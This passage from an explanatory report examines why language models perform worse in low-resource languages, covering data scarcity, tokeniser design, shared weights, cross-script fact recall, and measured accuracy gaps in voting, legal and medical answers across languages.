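error = minimum + A ÷ (model size)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

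The minimum is the unpredictability of the language itself, and the values of A, B, α and β come from the experiments. The formula represents cross-lingual transfer through "effective data". For Swahili, this counts all the Swahili text plus a fraction of the text in each other language, with larger fractions for the languages that help Swahili most.

It also discounts repeated text. A developer with little Swahili can show the model the same pages several times, but each reading adds less:

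effective data = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) ÷ λ]

Here U is the amount of unique text, D is the total amount the model is trained on, including repeats, and λ sets how fast repetition loses its value. For example, with one billion unique tokens and an illustrative λ of 0.5, training on them five times is equivalent to training once on 2.7 billion unique tokens, and training on them ten times is equivalent to 2.98 billion. More repetition can never raise this above 3 billion. In the experiments, returns diminished visibly for Hindi and Swahili after many repetitions.

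A model's languages also have to share its limited capacity. Longpre and colleagues calculated that multiplying the number of languages by *r*, without making the model worse at any existing one, takes about *r*^0.73 times as much total training text and a model about *r*^0.24 times as large. For four times as many languages, that means 2.74 times the text and 1.4 times the model size, which together require nearly four times the computing.

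A model trained on 1 trillion tokens split equally among ten languages has 100 billion tokens for each. To cover 40 languages just as well, it would need 2.74 trillion tokens, or about 68 billion for each. Each language needs almost a third less text of its own because the model also applies what it learns from the others.

That is encouraging for languages such as Czech or Indonesian, but the calculation only applies if enough text exists. The collection that Ojo and colleagues consulted for their tests of African languages had only 5 megabytes of Wolof, perhaps 2 million tokens. Even if training on other languages helps a lot, that is tens of thousands of times too little.

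How much a language benefits from training data in another language depends on which other language it is. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained on one language with models trained half on that language and half on another. Their transfer score is zero if the mixed model needs exactly twice as many tokens to do equally well, because the second language has then made no difference. If a single-language model needs 42 billion tokens and the mixed one needs 63 billion instead of 84 billion, the score is (84 − 63) ÷ 42, or +0.5.

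Most pairs scored below zero, meaning the languages interfered with each other. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39. Some closely related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese or Indonesian and Malay, did help each other. English was among the five best partners for 19 of 30 languages, more than any other language, though this may partly reflect the quality of English web text. Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner.

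Most pairs of languages interfere with each other, even though the formula for adding languages shows a benefit. This may be because a model trained on dozens of languages will usually include, for each language, a few others that help it, while a randomly chosen pair often won't help each other. English also gains less from other languages than they gain from it, so a company whose customers mostly write in English has a reason to keep other languages' shares of the training data small.

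### What happens when developers add the missing text

Adding training text narrows the gap in small models, as we would expect if a shortage of text causes it. In *Lugha-Llama*, Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B on carefully selected text in African languages, mixed with English educational pages. The new model scored highest among models of its size on IrokoBench, the test in 17 African languages, and beat the original by more than 10 percent on a separate question-answering test.

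They then translated some of the English educational pages into Swahili to see what had made them useful. They concluded that the pages helped mainly because of their content, not because they were in English. For exam questions, then, the gap in Swahili comes partly from a lack of good textbooks, which translation can supply.

Extra training on Nigerian speech and on Chinese state media also changed models, so native material can affect a model's opinions as well as its command of a language. The effect on local knowledge seems less consistent, since Zhang and colleagues found mixed results for models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian and Arabic.

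Most regional models start from a general one, and Longpre and colleagues' results suggest that this is usually sensible. For models with 2 billion weights, adapting an existing multilingual model gave better results than training from scratch until the training data reached between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Few languages have that much text.

Large general models have nonetheless overtaken regional ones on most broad tests. In 2024, GPT-4o scored far higher on the MILU exams than models built for a single Indian language. In 2026, none of the regional models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested predicted local opinion better than GPT-5.4.

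The regional models were far smaller and their makers had far less computing power, so their losses to larger models don't refute the data explanation. The results also show that a much larger model can make up for a lack of specialised text. Small specialised models compared best with larger models in narrow tasks, such as restoring missing accents in African languages, where one beat GPT-4o.

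## How does the design of a model put some languages at a disadvantage?

A model can score differently in two languages even if it was trained on equal amounts of text in each. The tokeniser may cut one language into far more pieces than the other, all of the model's languages have to share a limited number of weights, and the model may learn a fact in one language but fail to recall it in another. Newer tokenisers have greatly reduced the first problem. It is less clear how much each problem lowers scores, because experiments that fix one at a time have produced small or mixed gains.

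In *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) survey the research and conclude that models do worse in some languages mostly because of engineers' choices, not because those languages are harder to learn. Gaps between languages often shrink when researchers equalise how finely the tokeniser cuts the text, how many bytes the text takes up and how much content the model sees in training. Children learn whatever language surrounds them, and no language is hardest for them overall. This is only suggestive evidence about models, because children learn from speech, while a model learns from text that a program has already cut up. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from standard tests, which may leave out the languages with the least text.

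### How a tokeniser builds its vocabulary

Computers store text as bytes. In UTF-8, the usual standard, an English letter takes one byte, a Russian or Arabic letter two, and a Hindi letter or Chinese character three. Most tokenisers start from these bytes and build a vocabulary by a method called byte-pair encoding, which *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) describes in detail:

1. Take a large sample of text and treat every byte as a separate token.
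2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs.
3. Make the most frequent pair a new token, add it to the vocabulary and replace the pair with it throughout the sample.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the vocabulary reaches its planned size, usually between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens.

If most of the sample is in English, *t* and *h* soon merge into *th*, and *th* and *e* then merge into *the*. After enough rounds, most common English words are single tokens. Pairs of Arabic bytes are rarer in the sample, so fewer of them enter the vocabulary, and the first merges may only join the two bytes of a single letter. When the vocabulary is full, many Arabic words are still split into several tokens. The tokeniser then applies the same fixed list of merges to everything that users type.

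According to the University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026), GPT-4's tokeniser splits the request "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please." into 13 tokens, one for each of its 11 words and two punctuation marks. The Arabic version has nine words but becomes 34 tokens, as many as it has letters. GPT-4 therefore receives the English request as whole words and the Arabic one as something close to a string of letters.

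| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Chinese | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| Russian | 28 | 14 | 27 |
| Japanese | 28 | 17 | 22 |
| Arabic | 34 | 19 | 32 |

Chinese does well even though each character takes three bytes, probably because the samples contained plenty of Chinese text. GPT-5's tokeniser, first used with GPT-4o, has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, twice the size of GPT-4's, and the extra room went largely to languages other than English. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) gives the example of a short greeting that fell from 159 to 45 tokens in Telugu and from 27 to 24 in English. Telugu went from needing almost six times as many tokens as English to about twice as many.

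A larger vocabulary helps a language only if the developer gives that language a share of it. Gubler (2026) compared seven tokenisers on 100 languages in *Tokka-Bench*. The tokeniser of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fitted an average of 1.7 bytes of Hindi into each token, little more than half a letter. Google's Gemma 3 fits 9.3 bytes. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, has a vocabulary less than two thirds the size of Gemma 3's, but it is notably efficient in Chinese because so many of its tokens are Chinese. On average across languages, however, it is less efficient than Gemma 3.

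The tokenisers of Mistral and NVIDIA still need 10 to 13 times as many tokens for Tigrinya and Khmer as for the same number of characters in English. Google's tokeniser needs at most 3.4 times as many in any of the languages that Burkert and colleagues tested. All of the tokenisers cut up the same text, so the difference between them comes from their design and not from the languages.

### What the extra pieces do to a model

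Extra tokens use up the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, translated 120 short pieces of programming help from English into five languages. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, the Bengali versions needed 1.56 times as many tokens as the English ones, and the Yoruba versions 2.37 times as many. At those ratios, a window of 128,000 tokens holds only as much Bengali text as would take about 82,000 tokens in English, and as much Yoruba as would take about 54,000. Short questions are unaffected, but in a long conversation the earliest messages drop out of the window sooner.

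Yoruba did worst even though it uses the Latin alphabet, perhaps because its accents and the dots under some letters are rare in the tokeniser's vocabulary. The figure is approximate, since Roy and colleagues used machine translation for Yoruba and checked it only for obvious failures. Their results for open models are worse. With the tokeniser of Qwen2.5, Bengali needs 4.5 times as many tokens as English, and Tamil 6.55 times as many. A school that runs such a model offline to avoid fees therefore gets much less use out of its window. (Many services also charge by the token.)

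Fragmented text may also be harder for a model to learn from. If a developer trains a model on a billion tokens each of Yoruba and English, the Yoruba contains only as much content as 420 million tokens of English, at Roy and colleagues' ratio. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) points out that a tokeniser built only on English leaves other languages close to raw bytes, so the same text yields more training tokens. A company could therefore report a large number of Khmer tokens without having used much Khmer text.

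The pieces are also less useful for learning what words mean. A model can learn what a ticket is because the token for *ticket* appears in sentences about trains and concerts. But a token for half an Arabic letter appears in thousands of unrelated words, so the model first has to learn how such fragments combine. Shani and colleagues add that unrelated letters may happen to share a byte, and therefore a token, because of how text is encoded.

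Languages that build long words out of many parts have a further difficulty. The Turkish word *arabaları* can mean "the cars" as the object of a verb, and consists of *araba* (car), *lar* (plural) and *ı* (object). A tokeniser that splits the word into these parts gives the plural ending its own token, which recurs in many other nouns. One that splits it into *arabalar* and *ı* leaves the ending inside a longer token. Byte-pair encoding considers only frequency, so it may split the word either way.

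### Is Turkish harder than English?

Languages such as English pack several grammatical meanings into one short ending, and researchers have long found that models do better in them than in languages such as Turkish. The gap remained when researchers controlled for the number of training tokens. *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) confirmed the gap in almost 2,000 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages, and then tested three explanations.

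Arnett and Bergen found that badly placed cuts did not explain the gap. By their measure, tokenisers found the boundary between a word's stem and its endings more often in languages like Turkish than in languages like English. There was some evidence that the tokenisers used their vocabularies less efficiently, but the amount of training text, measured by content, mattered most. To measure content, they used the *byte premium*, the number of bytes a language needs to express what takes one byte in English. A language with a premium of 3 needs 30 megabytes of text to match the content of 10 megabytes of English. Most of the gap disappeared in models whose training text had been adjusted for the byte premium. They concluded that no language is harder for a model because of how it builds words.

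Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, reject that conclusion as premature. With adjusted text, the remaining gap had a p-value of 0.077, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8 percent of the time. This misses the usual 5 percent threshold for calling a gap real, but it does not prove that there is no gap. The test of where tokenisers cut words was also too lenient, because it checked only the boundary after the stem. A tokeniser that split *arabaları* into *araba* and *ları* got a full score despite missing the second boundary.

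Poelman and colleagues also object to comparing prediction errors between models with different tokenisers, since one model may be predicting whole words and the other fragments of words. They argue that no experiment has yet been controlled well enough to tell whether Turkish is harder for models than English.

In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenisers, each on one of 97 languages. Even with the same amount of text and the same vocabulary size, some languages needed far more tokens than others for the same content. English took up no space in the other languages' vocabularies, so its dominance can't fully explain why some languages need more tokens.

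Spaces between words account for part of the disadvantage. Most tokenisers can't merge text across a space, so a language that uses more words for the same content needs more tokens. When Arnett and colleagues removed this rule, the differences between languages shrank substantially. Choosing a separate vocabulary size for each language also helped. This part of the disadvantage comes from a real feature of the language combined with a rule that engineers can change. However, the three best predictors, including the share of spaces, together explained only about 30 percent of the variation.

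Vocabulary also seems to matter more than word order. In *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained small models on European Parliament speeches in ten languages after scrambling the words to different degrees. As a group, languages with flexible word order, such as Czech and Finnish, were no less affected by scrambling than English or French. The mix of common and rare words and word pieces in a language predicted the effect much better. Mayer Martins and colleagues still consider it unclear whether models can learn all languages equally well.

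Training runs by Longpre and colleagues provide the best support for the design explanation. As they increased model size and the amount of training text, errors fell at nearly the same rate in English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili, until fresh text in Hindi and Swahili ran short. If a language were much harder to learn, its errors would probably fall more slowly. But six languages, all with a fair amount of text, are a small sample, and a model can improve at the same rate in two languages and still perform worse in one of them.

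### Fairer tokenisers have not reliably raised scores

If uneven tokenisation causes much of the gap, a fairer tokeniser should raise scores in the languages it helps. In *Equity with Efficiency*, Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1.5 billion weights on the same text in English and ten other languages used in Southeast Asia, including Burmese, Khmer, Tamil and Thai. The models differed only in how the text was split into tokens.

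- **Standard byte-pair encoding** merges the most frequent pair at each step.
- **Parity-aware byte-pair encoding** chooses at each step the merge that most helps whichever language is currently worst off.
- **MYTE** replaces the usual bytes with short codes for meaningful parts of words.
- **Byte Latent Transformer** has no fixed vocabulary. It reads bytes and groups them into longer or shorter patches, depending on how predictable they are.

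In the table, the first column of figures is the average number of tokens per sentence compared with English. The next three are percentages of correct answers, and the last is a translation score out of 100.

| Method | Tokens (English = 1) | Logical inference (guessing gives 33) | Cause and effect (guessing gives 50) | Story endings (guessing gives 50) | Translation from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
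| Standard | 1.73 | 40.6 | 61.0 | 57.2 | 13.4 |
| Parity-aware | 1.24 | 40.4 | 58.7 | 56.7 | 11.4 |
| MYTE | 1.23 | 42.5 | 54.9 | 50.6 | 14.8 |
| Byte Latent Transformer | 2.87 | 36.3 | 53.3 | 56.5 | 10.8 |

Parity-aware encoding removed most of the inequality in token counts, but the model using it scored no higher on any of these tests and somewhat lower on two. MYTE did best at inference and translation, which suggests that splitting text into meaningful pieces can help. But it took more than four times as long to train as the standard method, and its model was barely better than guessing on story endings. Reading raw bytes still left languages unequal, because some need more bytes than others for the same content. Lee and colleagues suspect that the Byte Latent Transformer needs more text than low-resource languages have.

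All four models were weak, and many of their scores were not far above guessing, so the tests could easily have missed a real benefit. The developers of parity-aware encoding had earlier reported that it matched or beat the standard method on 13 multilingual tests. Arnett and colleagues note that studies disagree about whether fewer tokens lead to better scores, and the most careful experiment, which covered only English, found no connection.

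A fairer tokeniser gives speakers of Telugu or Yoruba more room in the context window, but it is still uncertain whether it also gives them better answers. The history of commercial models can't settle this question. GPT-4o had a better tokeniser than its predecessor and performed better in many languages, but OpenAI had also trained a new model, so the tokeniser may not explain the improvement.

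### Sharing a fixed number of weights

When training adjusts a model's weights to improve its predictions in Finnish, its predictions in Thai may get a little worse, because both languages use many of the same weights. Training on a few languages together can also improve performance in all of them, especially if they are related. But if developers keep adding languages to a model of fixed size, performance eventually falls even in the high-resource ones, a problem researchers call the "curse of multilinguality". *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, traces the observation to work by Conneau and colleagues in 2020.

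Longpre and colleagues measured both effects by training models on different numbers of languages, with equal amounts of text in each. Their results fit this formula, in which K is the number of languages:

error = minimum + A × K^0.11 ÷ (model size)^α + B × K^−0.04 ÷ (text per language)^β

The second term represents crowding. Going from 10 languages to 40 multiplies it by 4^0.11, an increase of about 16 percent. The third term represents the benefit languages get from each other, and the same change makes it about 5 percent smaller. The crowding term is divided by a number that grows with model size, so a larger model directly reduces crowding. More text also lowers the total error, but Longpre and colleagues found that it compensates for added languages less effectively than a larger model does. From this they estimated that covering four times as many languages requires a model 1.4 times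 as large.

Crowding therefore helps to explain the wide gaps in small models, though companies may also train those models on different text.

Crowding may not be inevitable. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the internal space in which a model represents meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, so going from 100 languages to 1,000 would take no more extra space than going from 10 to 100. But it also finds a decline in real models, so training apparently doesn't find the most compact arrangement. The proof also covers only how languages fit together in that space. A model still needs weights to store each language's words and facts written down in only one language.

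Developers can also reserve some weights for a single language or a group of related ones and share the rest. Shani and colleagues recommend this because it reduces interference between languages while keeping much of the improvement that training on one language brings to others.

### When a fact stays in one language

A model can answer a question correctly in one language and incorrectly in another, which a person who spoke both would be unlikely to do. In an example from *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), a model correctly answered in Arabic that Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia, but gave wrong answers in English and Swahili.

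The way a model represents languages internally helps explain such failures. A model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and researchers can examine what each layer computes. Studies from around 2020 found that mBERT, an early multilingual model, grouped languages internally by family. By 2024, researchers had evidence that newer models represent an idea separately from the language it is expressed in, and that neurons in the first and last layers do much of the language-specific processing.

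*Paths Not Taken* (2025) combines these findings into one account of how a model recalls a fact. If someone asks in Swahili what the main religion in Thailand is, the model's middle layers first retrieve the answer in a form close to the English word "Buddhism", and later layers translate it into Swahili. The middle layers may fail to retrieve the answer, or they may retrieve it correctly and the last layers may still produce the wrong Swahili word.

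A model sometimes gives the right answer in English instead of in the language of the question. *PolyFact* (2026) reports that the model it studied often did this when the question was in another language that uses the Latin script. Extra training meant to make recall more consistent across languages made the problem worse for questions about proper names.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed a model through pretraining and found that how often a fact appears in the training text largely explains whether the model recalls it correctly in a given language. The model still correctly recalled some facts that were rare in a language such as Catalan, and most of these were common in English.

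That pattern suggests that the model transfers facts from English, but it might instead have learned them from a few Catalan pages or guessed them from a name. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tests this by continuing to train an English model on Persian text and changing the data to rule out both alternatives. The model could recall a fact in Persian only if it had learned it well in English, but learning it well in English was not always enough. More English text can help Persian speakers, but not reliably.

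### A barrier between scripts

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, argue that the barrier is mainly between scripts rather than languages. They gave five open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, questions from ECLeKTic and a similar test, MultiLoKo, about obscure facts documented mostly in one language, such as details of a Serbian monastery. They then estimated what affected the chance of a correct answer, controlling for the model, the fact's original language and how well the model read the language of the question.

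A shared script raised the chance of a correct answer by 12 percentage points on one test and 13 on the other. Neither a shared language family nor asking in the original language made a measurable difference. By this account, a model that reads Swahili and Amharic equally well should recall a fact learned in English fairly easily in Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet, but less easily in Amharic, which does not. The Saudi example fits, since the model failed in two languages that use a different script from Arabic.

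The claim that the original language gives no extra help is harder to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' results on local knowledge. Models had better access to local facts in almost every local language than in English, including Latin-alphabet languages such as Polish and Dutch. Translation may have exaggerated that advantage, but Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have exaggerated the script barrier, because a rare name often has no agreed spelling in another script.

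To test whether names were the problem, researchers inserted the key name from each question, in its original script, at the start of the model's reasoning. For Qwen3-235B, accuracy on questions that crossed scripts rose from 26.1 to 28.6 percent, while accuracy on the others stayed at 32.7 percent. Adding the name closed more than a third of the gap between the two kinds of question. This suggests that users could try typing a foreign name in its original script if they know it.

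Training can teach a model to do some of this itself. Bandarkar and colleagues trained two models on a few hundred worked examples of reasoning about which original name a respelled name might stand for. Overall scores rose only modestly (by 0.8 points on ECLeKTic for Qwen3-30B), but they rose more on questions that crossed scripts and in low-resource languages. The examples were meant to change how the models searched for facts, not to supply missing ones, so the models must already have had some of the knowledge they had failed to use.

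### Reasoning in English before answering

If a model retrieves facts and reasons best in English, one remedy is to have it translate the question into English, answer it, and translate the answer back. Beibitkhan (2026) tested this in *Left Behind* on eight models, with 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. People wrote all three versions of each question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers for accuracy, fluency and completeness using an answer sheet.

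On average, the models scored 90.7 percent in English, 76.9 percent in Kazakh (13.8 points lower than English) and 74.0 percent in Mongolian (16.7 points lower). Results differed greatly between models.

| Models | English | Kazakh, direct | Kazakh, through English | Mongolian, direct | Mongolian, through English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 | 92.2 | 88.2 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
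| Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.2 | 79.2 | 81.3 | 75.3 | 79.7 |
| Aya Expanse | 82.3 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

Aya Expanse, which its developers built to be multilingual, often replied in Kyrgyz to questions in Kazakh and produced garbled Mongolian. Without it, the average gaps would be only about 6 points in Kazakh and 8 in Mongolian. The five models in the first row, which Beibitkhan classes as trained mainly on English, lost only four or five points.

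Going through English raised the scores of Qwen3 and DeepSeek by about two points in Kazakh and four in Mongolian, and slightly lowered the first group's scores. Beibitkhan suggests that the first group already relies on English internally, so explicit translation only adds two chances for error. This fits the account in *Paths Not Taken*, but the experiment didn't examine the models' internal workings. The two models answered 50 questions each, so a gain of two points is about two more fully correct answers out of 100, which could easily be chance.

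Other results give little reason to expect more from this method. Hämmerl and colleagues found that telling models to reason in English hardly helped with mathematics. The five models that Bandarkar and colleagues tested almost always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question, but the barrier between scripts remained.

Translating questions into English first may do harm when they are about local life. In INCLUDE-2.0, it lowered the scores of Gemini and Claude on questions about local facts. A Kazakh speaker who asks about a wedding custom may therefore get a better answer from a strong model without translation, even if translation would help the same person ask DeepSeek about chemistry.

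## What errors do users meet in health, elections and law?

Practical advice can be clearly worse in one language than another, even when both have plenty of digital text. When researchers tested six leading models on American voting questions in June 2026, 71 percent of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55 percent of the Spanish ones. On medical exams, the best models of 2025 did about as well in Swahili as in English but much worse in Wolof. These tests don't show how many people acted on a wrong answer or what harm resulted.

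### Voting questions in English and Spanish

The voting test comes from *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and online manipulation. For each of ten US states, the team wrote 15 questions a voter might ask, such as whether voting by mail is possible, and five leading questions built on false or misleading claims. They asked six models every question in both languages, with web search on, and collected 2,400 answers.

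For the ordinary questions, the researchers used official sources to list everything a complete answer needed, including deadlines and exceptions. Analysts then graded the answers with help from an AI model. They counted an answer as incomplete if its main point was right but it left out something, such as a required step, that could make the user lose their vote.

| Model | Accurate and complete, English (percent) | Accurate and complete, Spanish (percent) |
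|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84 | under 64 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64 | 40 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61 | 38 |

GPT-5.5 did better in Spanish than four of the other models did in English. A Spanish speaker who uses Muse Spark would therefore gain more by switching to GPT-5.5 than by switching to English.

The gap is much smaller on translated exams. In Anthropic's table, Claude Sonnet 5.5's Spanish score is 99.0 percent of its English score. On the voting questions, the slightly older Sonnet 4.6 reached only about 78 percent of its English score. The newer model may do better on those questions, but the type of test probably matters more, because an exam question only requires choosing the correct option, while an answer for a voter must include every step and deadline.

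Incomplete or unclear answers accounted for about 64 percent of the overall shortfall in Spanish. When asked in Spanish whether people could vote by mail, the models gave a complete answer 42 percent of the time, 35 percentage points less often than in English. Outdated or inaccurate answers also rose, from 12 percent in English to 18 percent in Spanish. Some answers translated election terms too literally and confused polling places with county election offices.

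Part of the gap may be because models search the web less often in Spanish. About 3 percent of English answers to the leading questions cited no source, compared with one in six Spanish answers. On the ordinary questions, fewer than one in ten Spanish answers without a source were complete. If models skipped the search as often on the ordinary questions as on the leading ones, this could explain roughly half of the 16-point gap. Less searching can't explain the whole gap, because Muse Spark didn't follow this pattern and still lost 23 points in Spanish.

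Many errors occurred in both languages, usually because a law had changed. Every model wrongly answered in at least one language that Pennsylvania could reject a mail ballot solely because the date on the envelope was missing or incorrect, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. Some answers suggested that anyone could return another voter's ballot, but doing so can be a crime in some states. Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4 instead of November 3.

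The models also left out facts that they could supply when asked directly, so voters who didn't know to ask could miss them. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but officials can still accept a ballot without it by checking the signature. When asked about this rule, the models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. They mentioned the identification number in nine of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, and explained the signature check in only four of those nine.

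The language gap almost disappeared on the leading questions. The models rejected the false or misleading claims in 91 percent of English answers and 89 percent of Spanish ones. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest the models did well because journalists had already corrected many of these claims. The models were less reliable on vaguer worries, such as the security of voting machines, so they might also handle a new local rumour less well.

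An earlier test, which Fortune (2024) reported days before that year's presidential election, put 25 election questions to five models. According to Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*, 52 percent of the Spanish answers contained inaccurate information, compared with 43 percent of the English ones. Errors now seem much rarer in both languages, but the Spanish error rate was 1.2 times the English rate then and 1.5 times in 2026. The two tests used different questions and definitions, so the increase may mean little.

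The 2026 figures probably overstate how often models fail on voting questions across the United States, because the team chose states with recent legal changes and a history of disputes. They asked each question only once per language, so small differences between models could be chance. They also reached five of the six models through developer APIs rather than the consumer apps, which may have extra election safeguards. The study did not follow any voters, so it can't show whether a wrong answer caused anyone to lose their vote.

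### Immigration, benefits and other law

Like voting rules, rules on immigration, benefits and renting differ between places, change often and have many exceptions, but they get less attention. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that their election results may not extend to less visible public services, because elections produce an unusual amount of official guidance and news coverage for models to draw on. Models may well do worse on housing benefit than on voting, but the study didn't test this.

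Evidence from other areas of law is less direct. The report of Canadian accountants correcting AI tax advice is anecdotal. Neither Wang and Suresh's experiment nor the exam questions in INCLUDE-2.0 measure how often real users get answers based on the wrong country's law.

Small error rates can compound when a legal question takes several steps to answer. Suppose a Dari speaker in Germany asks how long she has to appeal against the rejection of her asylum claim. The model has to interpret her Dari correctly, identify German law as the law that applies, state the current rule and explain any exceptions. If it gets each step right 90 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, the whole answer will be right about 66 percent of the time. If it gets each step right 97 percent of the time, which might be closer to its performance for an English speaker in the United States, the whole answer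 will be right about 89 percent of the time.

If a chat model used as a translator changes a date in an asylum seeker's statement, the applicant may appear to have contradicted earlier testimony, and someone who can't read the translation won't notice the error. Burkert and colleagues' translation tests show that this risk is real in the lowest-resource languages, but they don't show how often such errors affect asylum cases.

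A better test could copy the election study's design. Lawyers would list what a complete answer to each question must contain, and researchers would ask models the same questions in English and in applicants' own languages. Half of the questions could leave out the country, to show how many errors come from models applying the wrong country's law.

### Medical exams in 12 languages

The broadest comparison in health is *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 56 models in 12 languages. It used four sets of multiple-choice questions and two sets of questions about how two medical statements relate, such as whether they contradict each other. Nearly all the models did significantly worse in the four low-resource languages: Swahili, Zulu, Yoruba and Wolof.

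The table gives the percentage of correct answers in one of five runs on MedExpQA, a set of 125 medical exam questions.

| Model | English | Spanish | Swahili | Zulu | Yoruba | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.0 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.2 | 85.6 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 82.4 | 73.6 | 55.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 84.0 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 80.8 | 70.4 | 69.6 | 58.4 |
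| GPT-4o mini | 74.4 | 72.8 | 62.4 | 42.4 | 40.8 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6 | 44.8 | 25.6 | 8.0 | 12.8 | 26.4 |

Gemini did equally well in English and Swahili. GPT-5 did nearly equally well in both, but made almost four times as many mistakes in Wolof as in English. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run without an internet connection, answered nearly three quarters of the questions correctly in English but only one in twelve in Zulu. A clinic with Zulu-speaking patients would be making a serious mistake if it chose this model for its English results.

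None of these models is current, and Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its minimum reasoning setting. Claude Fable 5.2 would probably do much better in Yoruba, judging by its results on general exams, but Anthropic's table doesn't include Wolof, the weakest of the 12 languages.

Some of the gap may come from translation. Claude models translated the questions using a medical dictionary that covered only high-resource languages. In a blind check, medical experts rated samples of the Swahili and Yoruba translations but not the Wolof or Zulu ones. The quality of the questions is therefore least certain in the languages with the lowest scores.

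The overall averages are also misleading because they include a set of two-choice questions with some implausible results. Llama 3.3 70B scored 69.3 percent on this set in Wolof and 58.4 percent in English, but it is very unlikely to understand Wolof better than English. In Wolof, it may have favored one of the two answers, which happened to be correct more often.

Patients don't ask multiple-choice questions, so Yang and colleagues also tested two models on 30 open questions from HealthBench, which grades health answers against a list of what they should contain. They concluded that differences between languages persisted, but the results don't show that models do worse in low-resource languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.68 in Swahili, 0.54 in Yoruba, 0.52 in French and 0.44 in English. An AI model graded the English answers and different medical experts graded each of the other languages,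 so stricter grading could explain the low English score.

A translated exam can test whether a model can identify malaria in Wolof, but not whether it can name the drugs a rural clinic in Senegal stocks. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that local diseases and social conditions matter as much as language.

### What medical training changed

Training a model on medical text didn't reliably help. Google's MedGemma 27B averaged 64.8 percent across the 12 languages, six points more than the general model it was based on. The smaller MedGemma 4B gained about four points. Other medical models that improved generally gained less, and several got worse, some much worse. A product labeled as medical therefore won't necessarily give better answers in Zulu, or even in English.

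Yang and colleagues had more success when they trained four small models on medical questions in all 12 languages. The average score of Qwen3-4B rose from 43.8 to 62.2 percent, with the largest gains in low-resource languages. Results on HeadQA, a set of health exam questions, show that such training can also have drawbacks.

| Language | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after | MedGemma 4B, before | MedGemma 4B, after |
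|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76.5 | 71.7 | 69.4 | 61.4 |
| Spanish | 69.7 | 56.4 | 62.6 | 43.6 |
| Swahili | 19.3 | 43.5 | 45.5 | 44.4 |
| Zulu | 9.7 | 39.4 | 31.0 | 40.8 |
| Yoruba | 16.3 | 39.8 | 22.0 | 36.7 |
| Wolof | 14.2 | 41.7 | 20.7 | 36.6 |

The gap between languages narrowed partly because the English and Spanish scores fell. MedGemma lost 19 points in Spanish, which would leave a clinic with Spanish-speaking patients worse off. Average scores rose on most of the other question sets.

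Some of the gains also reflect better test-taking, not more medical knowledge. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 3.2 percent in Wolof on the questions with two possible answers. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so the model must usually have failed to give a usable answer. After training it scored 69.6 percent, and much of the improvement may have come from learning to reply in the required form.

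### Why users may not notice

People often judge an answer by how well it reads. Users can see that something is wrong when a reply in Mongolian is garbled, but they get no such sign when a fluent reply contains a false deadline. As models become more fluent in a language, users lose this warning sign, and accuracy may not improve as quickly.

Omissions are even harder to spot, because nothing in the text is false. In the election study, Spanish answers were more often incomplete than English ones, although they were about as long or longer. A voter who saw a long, orderly list of steps would have little reason to suspect that one was missing.

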